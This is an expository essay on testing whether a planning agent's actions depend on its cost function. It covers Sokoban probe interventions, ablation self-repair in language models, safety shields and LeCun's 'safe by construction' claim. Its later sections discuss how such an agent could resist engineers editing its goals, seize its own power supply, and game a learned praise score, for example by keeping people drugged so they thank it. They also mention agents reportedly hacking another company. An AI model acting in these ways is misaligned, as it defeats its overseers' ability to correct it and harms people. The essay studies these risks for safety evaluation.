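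An engineer can also test a policy-guided planner by varying its search budget. If an old prior is keeping the agent from choosing the new best action, more simulations should move it toward that action, as in the table of shares. More simulations make no difference to an agent that acts from its policy alone. Extra search can also lower performance, so the engineer should try the same budgets with the original cost. A shift that appears only with the new cost is evidence that the search uses that cost.

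She can also disable the policy by giving every action the same prior. In the example, this raises the short route's share at 10 simulations from 5% to 64%. If the agent then behaves sensibly under the old cost and switches under the new one, its planner works and the policy was hiding its effect. If the agent behaves badly under both costs, as He and colleagues' agents did in Lunar Lander and Breakout, she can't tell from the test whether the planner follows the cost. She can check whether bad predictions are the cause by replacing the learned model with a simulator, if one exists. But errors in the value function would remain, as they did in the breadth-first search.

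Testing in unfamiliar places removes the stored policy's advantage of practice, but it also makes planning harder. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores dropped sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but those agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the task. A cost test therefore works best in a place that is new to the policy but easy for the world model to predict, such as a new arrangement of familiar corridors. The engineer can check the model's predictions there before editing anything.

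### Changing the plan itself

If the cost affects behavior through a plan, changing the plan directly should also change behavior. Researchers have tried this with agents that learned to play Sokoban. Each agent is a single recurrent network, called a DRC, that processes every board several times before it moves. It has no separate cost module or explicit world model, and it learned by trial and error from rewards that came from the game. An experimenter therefore has no cost to edit in the trained network, but she can look for a plan in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

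In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the agent's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Together, the predictions formed connected paths that mostly matched what the agent went on to do.

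To test whether the agent used these paths, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. They used 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for the route of a box. Each set contained 25 original designs plus rotated and mirrored copies. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows success rates in percent for each of the network's three layers.

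| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The untrained probes sometimes succeeded too, so simply disturbing the network can make the agent take the other route. The trained probes did much better, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan they read.

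Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version on difficult standard levels. They changed the activations just enough to change the direction decoded by the probe, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. Editing the planned direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% under a looser count, in which they tried all three other directions and accepted any that worked without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. Editing the agent's own direction worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% under the looser count.

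The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why the low figures for the agent's own direction seem to conflict with Bush and colleagues' results. Bush and colleagues used handmade levels with two complete routes and intervened on many squares. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single steps in levels where the movements of the boxes contain most of the solution.

When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This might mean that the network compares plans by something like expected reward. But the edit affected only one square at a time, so the rest of the old plan may have survived in the other squares. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. In a later study of such a network, *Path Channels and Plan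 Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found connections that extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Negative values at obstacles erase the last few steps of a blocked path, which lets another path form.

The Sokoban experiments test the link from plan to action. They leave open whether a cost inside the agent determines the plan, since these agents have no such part to change. In a robot with a cost module, the engineer could test both links together:

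1. She removes the wet-patch charge and checks that the planner's output changes from the long route to the short one.
2. She keeps the new cost but replaces the planner's output with the old plan in every cycle, because a working planner would otherwise undo the replacement at the next step.
3. She sends the robot to the fork. If the cost affects the wheels only through the plan, the robot should take the long route again.

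A policy that reads the cost weights, running beside a planner whose output is unused, would also fall short at the last step. The planner's output would change as predicted after the edit, but the wheels would not depend on it.

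## When do redundant pathways hide or distort the effect of a cost term?

The filtered planner has no stored route and no outdated critic, and it adds up costs correctly. Yet it stays on the long route after the engineer removes the wet-patch charge, because the part that proposes plans never offers it a wet one. She might conclude that the charge does nothing. Removing the filter as well shows that she would be wrong:

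| | Filter in place | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-patch charge of 5 | long (the only proposal) | long (9 against 7) |
| No wet-patch charge | long (the only proposal) | short (4 against 7) |

The robot takes the long route around the puddle if either the cost term or the filter is in place, and drives through the puddle only when both are removed. An engineer who removes one, puts it back and then removes the other would therefore find no cause for the long route. The filter is a redundant pathway, a second mechanism inside the agent that can produce the same behavior without the cost term under test.

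### Causes that stand in for each other

Most experiments on the insides of neural networks treat one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows where this test fails, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. In the overdetermination case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so neither passes the test. In the preemption case, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, so again neither rock passes the test.

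The filtered planner is a case of preemption. The filter acts before the cost module, so no wet state ever reaches the module, and the charge is like Billy's rock. If the filter instead came after the planner and vetoed wet plans, the planner would already have chosen the dry route and the filter would have nothing to veto. The table would look the same in both designs. To find out which part produces the dry route in normal operation, the engineer has to log the inputs to both the filter and the cost module.

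Two cost terms can overdetermine a route, as the charges of 5 each for water and wheel slip did earlier. The robot switches only if both are removed. Removing one doesn't change its choice, but the engineer can see the short route's total fall from 14 to 9. Mueller notes that causes in neural networks usually add up like this, so a continuous measurement can show the effect of each. In 2024 he knew of no large language model with truly simultaneous redundant causes, although researchers had already found preemption. With the filtered planner, the engineer can't see a similar drop, because the planner never computes a total for the wet route.

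Finding no effect therefore shows only that the charge was not necessary under the test conditions. A cause can contribute to an effect without being necessary for it, which is the standard meaning of an overdetermining cause according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017). An engineer who deletes the charge because it "has no effect" leaves the filter as the robot's only protection against water, and if someone later removes the filter for the same reason, the robot will get wet.

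### Where duplicates come from

An agent can acquire a duplicate without anyone designing one. In an agent with a cost module, there are several places to look:

- A correlated cost term, such as the charge for wheel slip, penalizes the same states for a different reason.
- The critic may still contain the old charge, as in the short-horizon planner.
- A proposer that learned only from careful driving would rarely suggest a wet route, so it would act as a filter. LEAP's proposal network, which learned from expert recordings, could have this effect.
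- A world model that learned only from dry trips has never seen the robot leave a puddle. If it wrongly predicts that the robot would be stuck there for four extra steps, the short route costs 8 even at w = 0, and the robot stays on the long one.
- The configurator may reweight the remaining terms. Suppose the slip charge is normally 1, so that the short route costs 10. Removing the wet-patch charge lowers this to 5. If the configurator reacts by raising the slip charge to 4, the total is 8 and the robot doesn't switch.
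- An external safety filter blocks wet plans whatever the cost module returns.

Unlike in the other cases, the configurator creates the duplicate only in response to the edit. The engineer can detect it by comparing every weight before and after the edit, and prevent it by holding the other weights fixed.

### A planner with a safety shield

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, built a parking system with a safety filter in two places. It uses the LeWM world model with its encoder and predictor frozen. One planning cycle works roughly as follows:

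1. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences close to its current plan, 192 of them for the simulated car.
2. The world model predicts the result of each sequence, and a further network converts the prediction into positions and headings. Another network marks unsafe areas in the camera image.
3. The shield adds a margin for error around the predicted path. The margin comes from 1,000 recorded trips kept out of the training data, and it is wide enough to contain the whole real path in at least 95% of comparable cases.
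4. The shield checks each sequence from the beginning. It keeps the longest opening part from which the vehicle could still brake safely, and replaces the rest with braking.
5. The planner averages the screened sequences, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and draws a new batch around the average.
6. After several rounds, the shield screens the final average too. This is necessary because an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may hit it.

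The vehicle then carries out the first 0.2 seconds of the plan and starts again. Kim and colleagues tested the system on 96 parking problems in each of three settings. The table gives success rates in percent:

| System | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |
| Shield without the margin for error | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
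| No shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| LeWM with a penalty for predicted collisions | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |

The full system broke no safety rule in 288 trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Without the shield, the tractor with trailer broke a rule in 34.4% of trials. The system that relied on a penalty broke a rule in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials in the three settings, but it also predicted safety differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the shield's effect. The margin covers errors in the predicted motion, but not errors in the map of unsafe areas.

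Suppose an engineer also gives this planner a safety penalty, then removes it to see whether it matters. Like the Boltzmann-rational planner, this one weights each plan in proportion to exp(−J/λ). If the penalty applies only to plans that the shield would reject, every screened plan has a penalty of 0. Removing the penalty changes no plan's cost or weight, so with the same random numbers the vehicle drives exactly as before. The engineer could have derived this result without a trial, and it doesn't show whether the planner responds to the penalty. Kim and colleagues observe that their constraint term drops out of the weights for the same reason. In their experiments, they switch off the shield or its margin, but they never remove a safety cost while the shield is on.

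A penalty that rises as the vehicle gets closer to an obstacle could still have an effect. Take two screened plans with λ = 1. One passes close to a parked car and has a task cost of 10, while the other leaves more room and costs 11. A closeness penalty of 2 raises the first plan's total to 12, so the roomier plan gets 73% of the weight. Without the penalty, it gets 27%, and the vehicle would park closer to its neighbor but would not hit it. An engineer would find this effect by measuring the distance between the vehicles, but not by counting collisions, which would be zero both times.

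To learn whether the penalty can prevent collisions by itself, she has to switch off the shield and compare trials with and without the penalty, preferably in a simulator. She can leave the shield on when she tests the terms for reaching the goal. If she assigns a different parking space, the vehicle should go there, provided the shield allows a path to it.

### When other parts compensate

In language models too, removing one part can change what another part contributes. These models have no cost module or planner, so the experiments below can illustrate the logic of ablation but can't show how a robot would behave.

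A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running sum, and uses the final sum to score every possible next word. A researcher can measure both how much a layer directly adds to the top word's score and how far that score falls when she replaces the layer's output. One would expect the score to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers also depend on its output.

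McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the top word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributed 1 point would seem to contribute only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout could not explain the effect.

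McGrath and colleagues illustrate two possible mechanisms with an output y = x + f, where x is the part the researcher removes. Under erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 with or without x. Under self-repair, f is 0 while x is present and takes x's original value when x is removed. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though x produced the whole output under self-repair and never affected it under erasure.

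*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such backups can hide. The study tested GPT-2 small, an older language model, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that write the right name, and eight heads that back them up. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

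In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that anything switches on when a signal is removed. They studied four larger models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the preference for the correct answer. They gradually changed this signal from its normal value, through zero, to the value for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later parts. The contributions of 68 parts changed approximately linearly, and 52 of these parts were counterweights, meaning that they opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at two new settings with a median error of 9% of the response's range. On this account, a counterweight always opposes the main signal, and removing the signal merely ends that opposition. McGrath and colleagues had also found roughly linear responses,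 although they described some of them as repair.

Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten information-retrieving heads from a small model one by one. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the answer stopped suppressing it. The main point for a cost test holds under either account: the effect of removing a part can understate what that part was contributing.

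They also suggest testing more than one size of edit. Suppose one configurator raises the slip charge by 1 for every 1 that w falls, while a second raises it from 1 to 4 only when w reaches 0. Under the first, the short route costs 10 at every value of w, so the robot stays on the long route. Under the second, the short route costs 6 at w = 1, so the robot takes it, but 8 at w = 0, so the robot returns to the long route. Testing only w = 0 would therefore not distinguish the two configurators.

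### The right behavior by the wrong route

A pathway can also create an effect where the part under test has none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output equals x, and x reaches it only through the third unit, because the first unit has a weight of 0 and the second is always 0.

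A researcher who runs the network on 1 and wants it to behave as if the input were 5 could copy the third unit's value from a run on 5. She could also copy only the sum of the first two units and keep their difference. On an input of 5 their values are 5 and 0, so the sum is 5. On an input of 1 they are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. The new values are therefore 3 and 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output she wanted, but the increase comes from the second unit, which is never active in normal operation.

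Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence as Gong and colleagues. They used training to find a pattern in one layer that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Copying this pattern from another sentence reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the pattern that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

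Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that the third unit in the small network, which plainly carries the signal, fails the same check, because removing the part that the output doesn't depend on reduces the unit's effect from 4 to 0.8. They also note that the pattern in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of about half still matters, because several parts usually contribute to an answer and three such shifts would be enough to change it.

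A later paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), makes the dispute easier to judge. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a network's state is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately sum to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. In the three-unit network, copying the sum of the first two units adds 4 to the output, copying their difference subtracts 4, and copying the third unit adds 4, for a total of 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the excess comes largely from how researchers train these interventions. When the training rewarded ever larger effects, the learned part's effect far exceeded the whole's just before the output. When they changed only the training target, so that the part had to match the whole's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

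*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that common interventions often push a network's activity outside its normal range. This may be harmless or may activate hidden pathways, and the paper gives no general way to tell which. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. On a pronoun task, when these pathways produced visibly abnormal activity, 81% to 100% of a trained intervention's successes relied on them. Measuring how far the edited state was from normal states did not identify these cases. A better method was to force the activity after the edit back into its normal range and check whether the answer stayed the same, but this became unreliable when each unit was within its range and only the combination was unusual.

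In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen barred the intervention from using the normal signal in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such units. The problem may be rare for ordinary edits but common for edits found by searching for ones that work.

A robot could have a similar hidden pathway. Suppose its software treats any negative cost as a fault and sends the robot to the dock by the shortest path. The engineer reverses the sign of the wet-patch charge, so the wet state costs −4 and a planner would take the short route. The robot does take it, but only because of the fault routine. She can expose this by restoring w = 5 and giving a bonus of 2 for each of the two carpeted steps, which then cost −1 each. The long route now costs 3 and the short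 one 9, so a planner would take the long route, but the fault routine would still choose the short one. She should also choose her edits in advance, because if she keeps trying edits until one produces the predicted route, she may select the one that triggers the fault.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to remove the suspected parts jointly, but testing every combination of k parts takes 2ᵏ conditions. The wet-patch cost term and the six possible duplicates listed earlier make seven parts, which means 128 conditions, or 1,280 trips at ten per condition. Some parts also can't simply be removed. The engineer would have to retrain the critic, hold the configurator fixed and replace the world model with a simulator.

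She can begin with fewer conditions by removing all the parts at once and then restoring each one by itself. Including the original condition, this takes k + 2 conditions for k parts, or nine for seven. It identifies any part that can keep the robot on the long route on its own, but misses parts that are only sufficient together. For example, if the charges for water and slip are 2 each, the short route's total cost is 6 with one of them and 8 with both, and only 8 is high enough to keep the robot on the long route. Only the full set of conditions is guaranteed to reveal every such combination.

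Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from parts already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining part, both with the known parts in place and with them removed, and rank the parts by how much the effect grows. For 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 evaluations of the model. Their ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To check that this wasn't just a response to heavy damage, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the ranking then did no better than chance. The engineer can run the same kind of control by removing a charge and a filter unrelated to water.

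An interaction effect summarizes the two-by-two table in one number. Let A be the share of trips on the long route. The interaction is

I = A(both removed) − A(charge removed) − A(filter removed) + A(neither removed)

which is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for the filtered planner. A value of 0 would mean that the two removals simply add up. Because the formula combines four averages instead of two, it has twice the variance of a simple comparison when the noise is similar in every condition. Equal precision requires twice as many trips per condition, and so four times as many in all. The result also depends on what the engineer measures. With charges of 5 each for water and slip, the interaction in route choice is −1, but the interaction in the short route's total is 4 − 9 − 9 + 14 = 0. The two charges add up perfectly, and the interaction in the choice comes from the threshold at 7.

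Setting two pathways in conflict can need fewer conditions. Suppose the fork also has a third route of nine dry steps with no carpet, and the engineer moves the charge of 5 from water to carpet. The wet route now costs 4, the carpeted one 17 and the new one 9. A planner without a filter should take the wet route, and a planner behind the filter should take the new one. If the robot ignores the new cost and still avoids water, it should take the carpeted route, as before. One edit can therefore separate three explanations, but the engineer needs a fork where each explanation predicts a different route. The result also shows only which pathway determines the choice when the two conflict, not what the other could do alone.

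She can also choose replacement values that occur in normal operation. Setting the cost module's whole output for the wet state to 0 gives it a value that no step normally has. Setting it to 1, the cost of a dry step, removes the charge without this side effect. An average of several normal values isn't always safe, since it may be a value that never occurs. Keeping to normal values also rules out informative edits, such as reversing a sign, and normal values can still form an unfamiliar combination, as in Liu and Chen's hardest cases.

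None of these methods tests a pathway that the engineer hasn't listed. If the robot stays on the long route after she has removed everything on her list, either something else keeps it there or its search is failing. If it switches, nothing left is enough to keep it on the long route at that fork, but an unlisted part may still contribute. Suppose the cost module also has a forgotten charge of 2 for humid air that applies once on the short route. With the filter and the wet-patch charge gone, the short route costs 6 and the robot takes it, as she predicted. With the filter gone and w at 2, she predicts that the short route will cost 6 and the robot will switch, but the route actually costs 8 and the robot stays on the long one. She would discover the forgotten charge only if she tested a value of w between 1 and 3.

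## What does a passed test leave unproved?

If the engineer has found every cost term and every filter, and the robot does what she predicts after each edit, she has good evidence that its actions depend on its cost. LeCun makes the larger claim that agents of this kind are safe by design, which needs further premises that a cost-perturbation test doesn't check.

### What "safe by design" requires

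In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun described a system that "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails" and called this architecture "safe by construction". He made the same claim in February 2026 in a dispute with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him. According to LeCun, Bengio had argued at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. In a post reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun instead calls for systems that must, "by construction", fulfill the goals people give them and respect the guardrails. In his view, language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

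Bengio's own statements leave more room for agents. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that a predictor without goals could improve the guardrails that companies place around agents that do have goals. Such a guardrail monitors the agent from outside, whereas LeCun would build guardrails into the cost that the agent minimizes.

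LeCun's conclusion needs at least four premises:

- The agent's actions depend on its cost, including the guardrails.
- The cost is high for the outcomes that people want to avoid.
- Perception and the world model represent those outcomes correctly, so that the cost module can score them.
- The agent in use still works like the agent that the engineer tested.

A passed test supports the claim that actions depend on the cost. It is also some evidence against a hidden goal, since the robot chose the lowest-cost plan at the forks she tried.

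A pass doesn't show that the robot will always obey a guardrail. With w = 5, a full planner drives through the water wherever the dry route is 6 steps longer. A planner that minimizes a sum will break any guardrail with a finite charge once obeying it adds more to the sum than the charge does. The robot passes the test by making this same trade when it switches routes at w = 3.

LeCun may have a stricter design in mind. According to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a Chinese-language report of an interview with him, the system first rejects every plan that violates a safety constraint and then picks the remaining plan that comes closest to the goal. A robot built this way would refuse the wet route however long the detour, and would have to stay where it was if every route were wet. It would have no w to edit, so the engineer could instead remove the constraint and check that the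 robot then takes the short route. She could also keep the constraint and try forks with very long detours, to check whether the constraint is really a large penalty.

### The right wiring and the wrong cost

A passed test doesn't show that the cost module reflects what the designers wanted, because the test only compares the robot's plan with the plan that minimizes the edited cost. After the engineer reverses the sign of the wet-patch penalty, a robot that parks in the puddle gets the full score of 1.

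LeCun has described a real incident in similar terms. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", blamed badly designed containment, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right about the cause, doing as they were asked did not make the agents safe. The incident isn't evidence against LeCun's own design, because the agents were not built to it.

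Byrnes, who works on this problem full time, argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives good reason to expect a controllable or well-meaning agent. He thinks three of the terms LeCun suggests, for pain, hunger and curiosity, make such an agent less likely. If a low battery raises a robot's cost, and the robot predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by gaining control of its own power supply. Many other goals would give an agent similar reasons to gather resources and keep running, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Byrnes says deleting the three terms would not be enough. An agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives it a reason to stay switched on.

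LeCun also suggests terms for human company, praise, and the joy or pain of people nearby, and Byrnes guesses at how an engineer might compute them. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings for any frame, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it continually. The network might give this scene the best possible rating on every question. He sees no strong reason to believe that the agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't say it necessarily would.

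In this design, the learned scoring network has to generalize correctly from people's ratings to scenes unlike any they rated, and the learned critic has to do the same from past intrinsic costs to plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes argues that planning makes both problems harder, because the search selects for low scores, including those that are low by mistake.

Suppose a familiar plan costs 7, and the robot also considers unfamiliar plans that would actually cost 9. Its estimates for the unfamiliar plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar plan then has a 2.3% chance of having a lower estimated cost than the familiar one. The chance that at least one does is 21% with ten unfamiliar plans and 99.9% with 300, the number that LeWorldModel draws in each round. A wider search therefore makes this robot more likely to choose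 a worse plan. It would still pass the test, because the engineer predicts its choice using the same mistaken estimates.

She can find the critic's errors by comparing its estimates with the intrinsic cost that follows. The scoring network's errors are harder to find, because the agent contains no better number to compare them with, so people have to judge the new scenes. Another option is to penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this has some promise, but expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and invent.

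In the discussion under his post, Byrnes said his main concern is an agent that carries out a harmful plan because its planner, critic and world model all work as intended. Such an agent would pass the test. A commenter named two other ways to fail: the critic may never learn to estimate future cost well, and the actor may end up optimizing something other than the critic's output. A cost-perturbation test can help detect the second.

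Another commenter proposed training the cost module mostly by prediction, so it learns what a typical person would feel. Byrnes objected that a network trained to predict the next video frame can't be queried about feelings. Someone could train a classifier on the network's internal representations, using labeled examples, but this is the same supervised step as in his reconstruction, with a better starting point.

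In the interview transcribed by Digital Watch, LeCun conceded that designing or training the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he considers it feasible. He expects to start with systems at the level of a rat or a cat, which would leave time to make them safe. He compared the chance of a dangerous failure to the chance of one's next jetliner blowing up, which is tiny because engineers have spent decades improving jet engines. That comparison describes what he expects after similar work on AI, so it isn't evidence that the work will succeed.

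鉅亨網 reports a more specific defense from LeCun, who acknowledges that the cost function may be badly designed and the world model inaccurate, but says engineers can debug and verify such failures. A passed test gives this defense some support. If the robot's actions depend on its cost, correcting the cost should correct its behavior, whereas a robot with a stored policy would carry on as before. But the engineer first has to find the error, and one correction may not be enough. In the example, about seven of the 300 unfamiliar plans have a lower estimated cost than the familiar one. If she corrects only the estimate for the plan the robot chose, about six others remain, and the robot will choose one of those. For this reason, Byrnes doubts that developers could simply patch such problems as they appear.

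### From the tested copy to the sealed agent

LeCun bans outside changes to the intrinsic cost to keep the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. To run the test, the engineer therefore has to either use a copy of the robot whose intrinsic cost can be edited, or leave that protection in place and change the intrinsic cost's weights through the configurator.

A result from the unlocked copy applies to the sealed robot if the two perform the same calculations. She can confirm that their software and trained parameters match except for the lock. She can then run both at w = 5 with the same starts and random numbers, and compare the totals they compute for every plan. This evidence is much weaker if the sealed version runs its cost module on separate hardware, with a different connection to the planner. The two robots might then agree at w = 5 even if the sealed planner never received the cost,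 so the match would again be only passive behavioral agreement.

Using the configurator avoids this problem because she tests the robot that people will use. But she can only change the weights of existing terms. She can't add a penalty for carpet or override the module's output, which are the edits that exposed the weight-reading policy. A policy that received all the weights as inputs could pass every test that only changes weights.

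This method also reveals a weakness in the guardrail. If the robot drives through the puddle when the configurator sets w to 0, a faulty configurator could cause the same behavior in normal use. The designers could prevent this by restricting w to values between 4 and 8. The robot would then take the dry route at the original fork for every permitted value. To test whether changing w changes the route, the engineer would need another fork, such as the one where the dry route is 6 steps longer.

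A more capable agent might interfere with the test. According to Byrnes, almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect its goals from outside changes. A planner evaluates predicted futures with its current cost module. If it could predict that an engineer was about to lower w, and that it would then drive through water, it would assign that outcome a high cost and might look for a way to prevent the edit. The robot at the fork can't do this, because its world model predicts corridors and floors but not engineers.

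Sealing the intrinsic cost doesn't stop the rest of the agent from learning. After enough trips, the robot may compile its route into a policy and stop planning at that fork. The earlier pass would then no longer describe how it acts there. The engineer can periodically make a new copy, unlock it and repeat the edits.

Learning can also change what the sealed cost responds to. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that the intrinsic cost takes the agent's learned representations as input, not raw camera data. Byrnes agreed that this might help the scoring network handle unfamiliar scenes. But people would have to label representations they may not understand, and those representations keep changing as the agent learns. He said he didn't see how an unchanging cost was supposed to work with them.

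Suppose the wet-patch term adds 5 whenever one number in the robot's representation exceeds 0.5. At the time of the test, wet floors give about 0.9 and dry floors about 0.1. After further training, the encoder represents water differently, and wet floors give 0.4. The lock has kept the term unchanged, but the term no longer adds 5 for wet floors. The short route's total cost is now 4, so the robot drives through the puddle.

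Another commenter replied that immutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" part can be one that developers change slowly and carefully between versions, and they could treat the world model the same way. For the robot, they would freeze the encoder within each version and repeat the test before releasing the next. The robot could not learn to recognize anything new until then. The commenter suggested that the highest levels of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for five years so that people could adjust to the new kind of mind.

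A robot that passes at some forks may still fail at others. If it behaves as predicted at all 60 forks drawn at random from those it will meet, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate at such forks is below about 5%. This limit doesn't apply to new kinds of forks. The limit can also fail for a planner that chooses where to go, because the planner may favor unusual places where its cost estimates are too low.

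### A wet floor that looks dry

Suppose the robot has passed every edit of w at the original fork without help from a stored policy or redundant pathway. The engineer then sets w back to 5 and seals the cost module.

The puddle later dries, and the building gets a new cleaning machine that leaves a thin, clear film of water where the puddle was. The robot's encoder learned about water from dark puddles with visible edges, and it represents the film the same way as a dry floor. Even a well-trained encoder can omit such a detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that his systems learn representations that leave out details they cannot predict. This makes prediction feasible, but it doesn't guarantee that the representations keep every detail important for safety.

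The predicted states now contain no wet patch, so the short route costs 4 + 5 × 0 = 4, against 7 for the long one. The robot takes the short route and slips. Raising w to 5,000 would not help, because the robot would multiply it by 0.

Slipping might even make the short route more attractive. Suppose each slip costs 5 and one in ten dry-looking patches has the film. The critic can't distinguish these patches from dry ones, so it learns to predict an average extra cost of 0.5 per step. The short route then costs 6 and the long one 10.5, which increases the short route's cost advantage from 3 to 4.5.

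The robot would pass the test even here. The engineer predicts its choice by running both routes through the robot's own encoder and world model. The totals are 4 and 7 at every value of w, so she expects the short route every time. The wet-patch term always returns 0, which looks correct unless she knows the floor is wet. To find the fault, she has to measure the moisture on the floor and compare it with the robot's representation, which doesn't require editing the cost.
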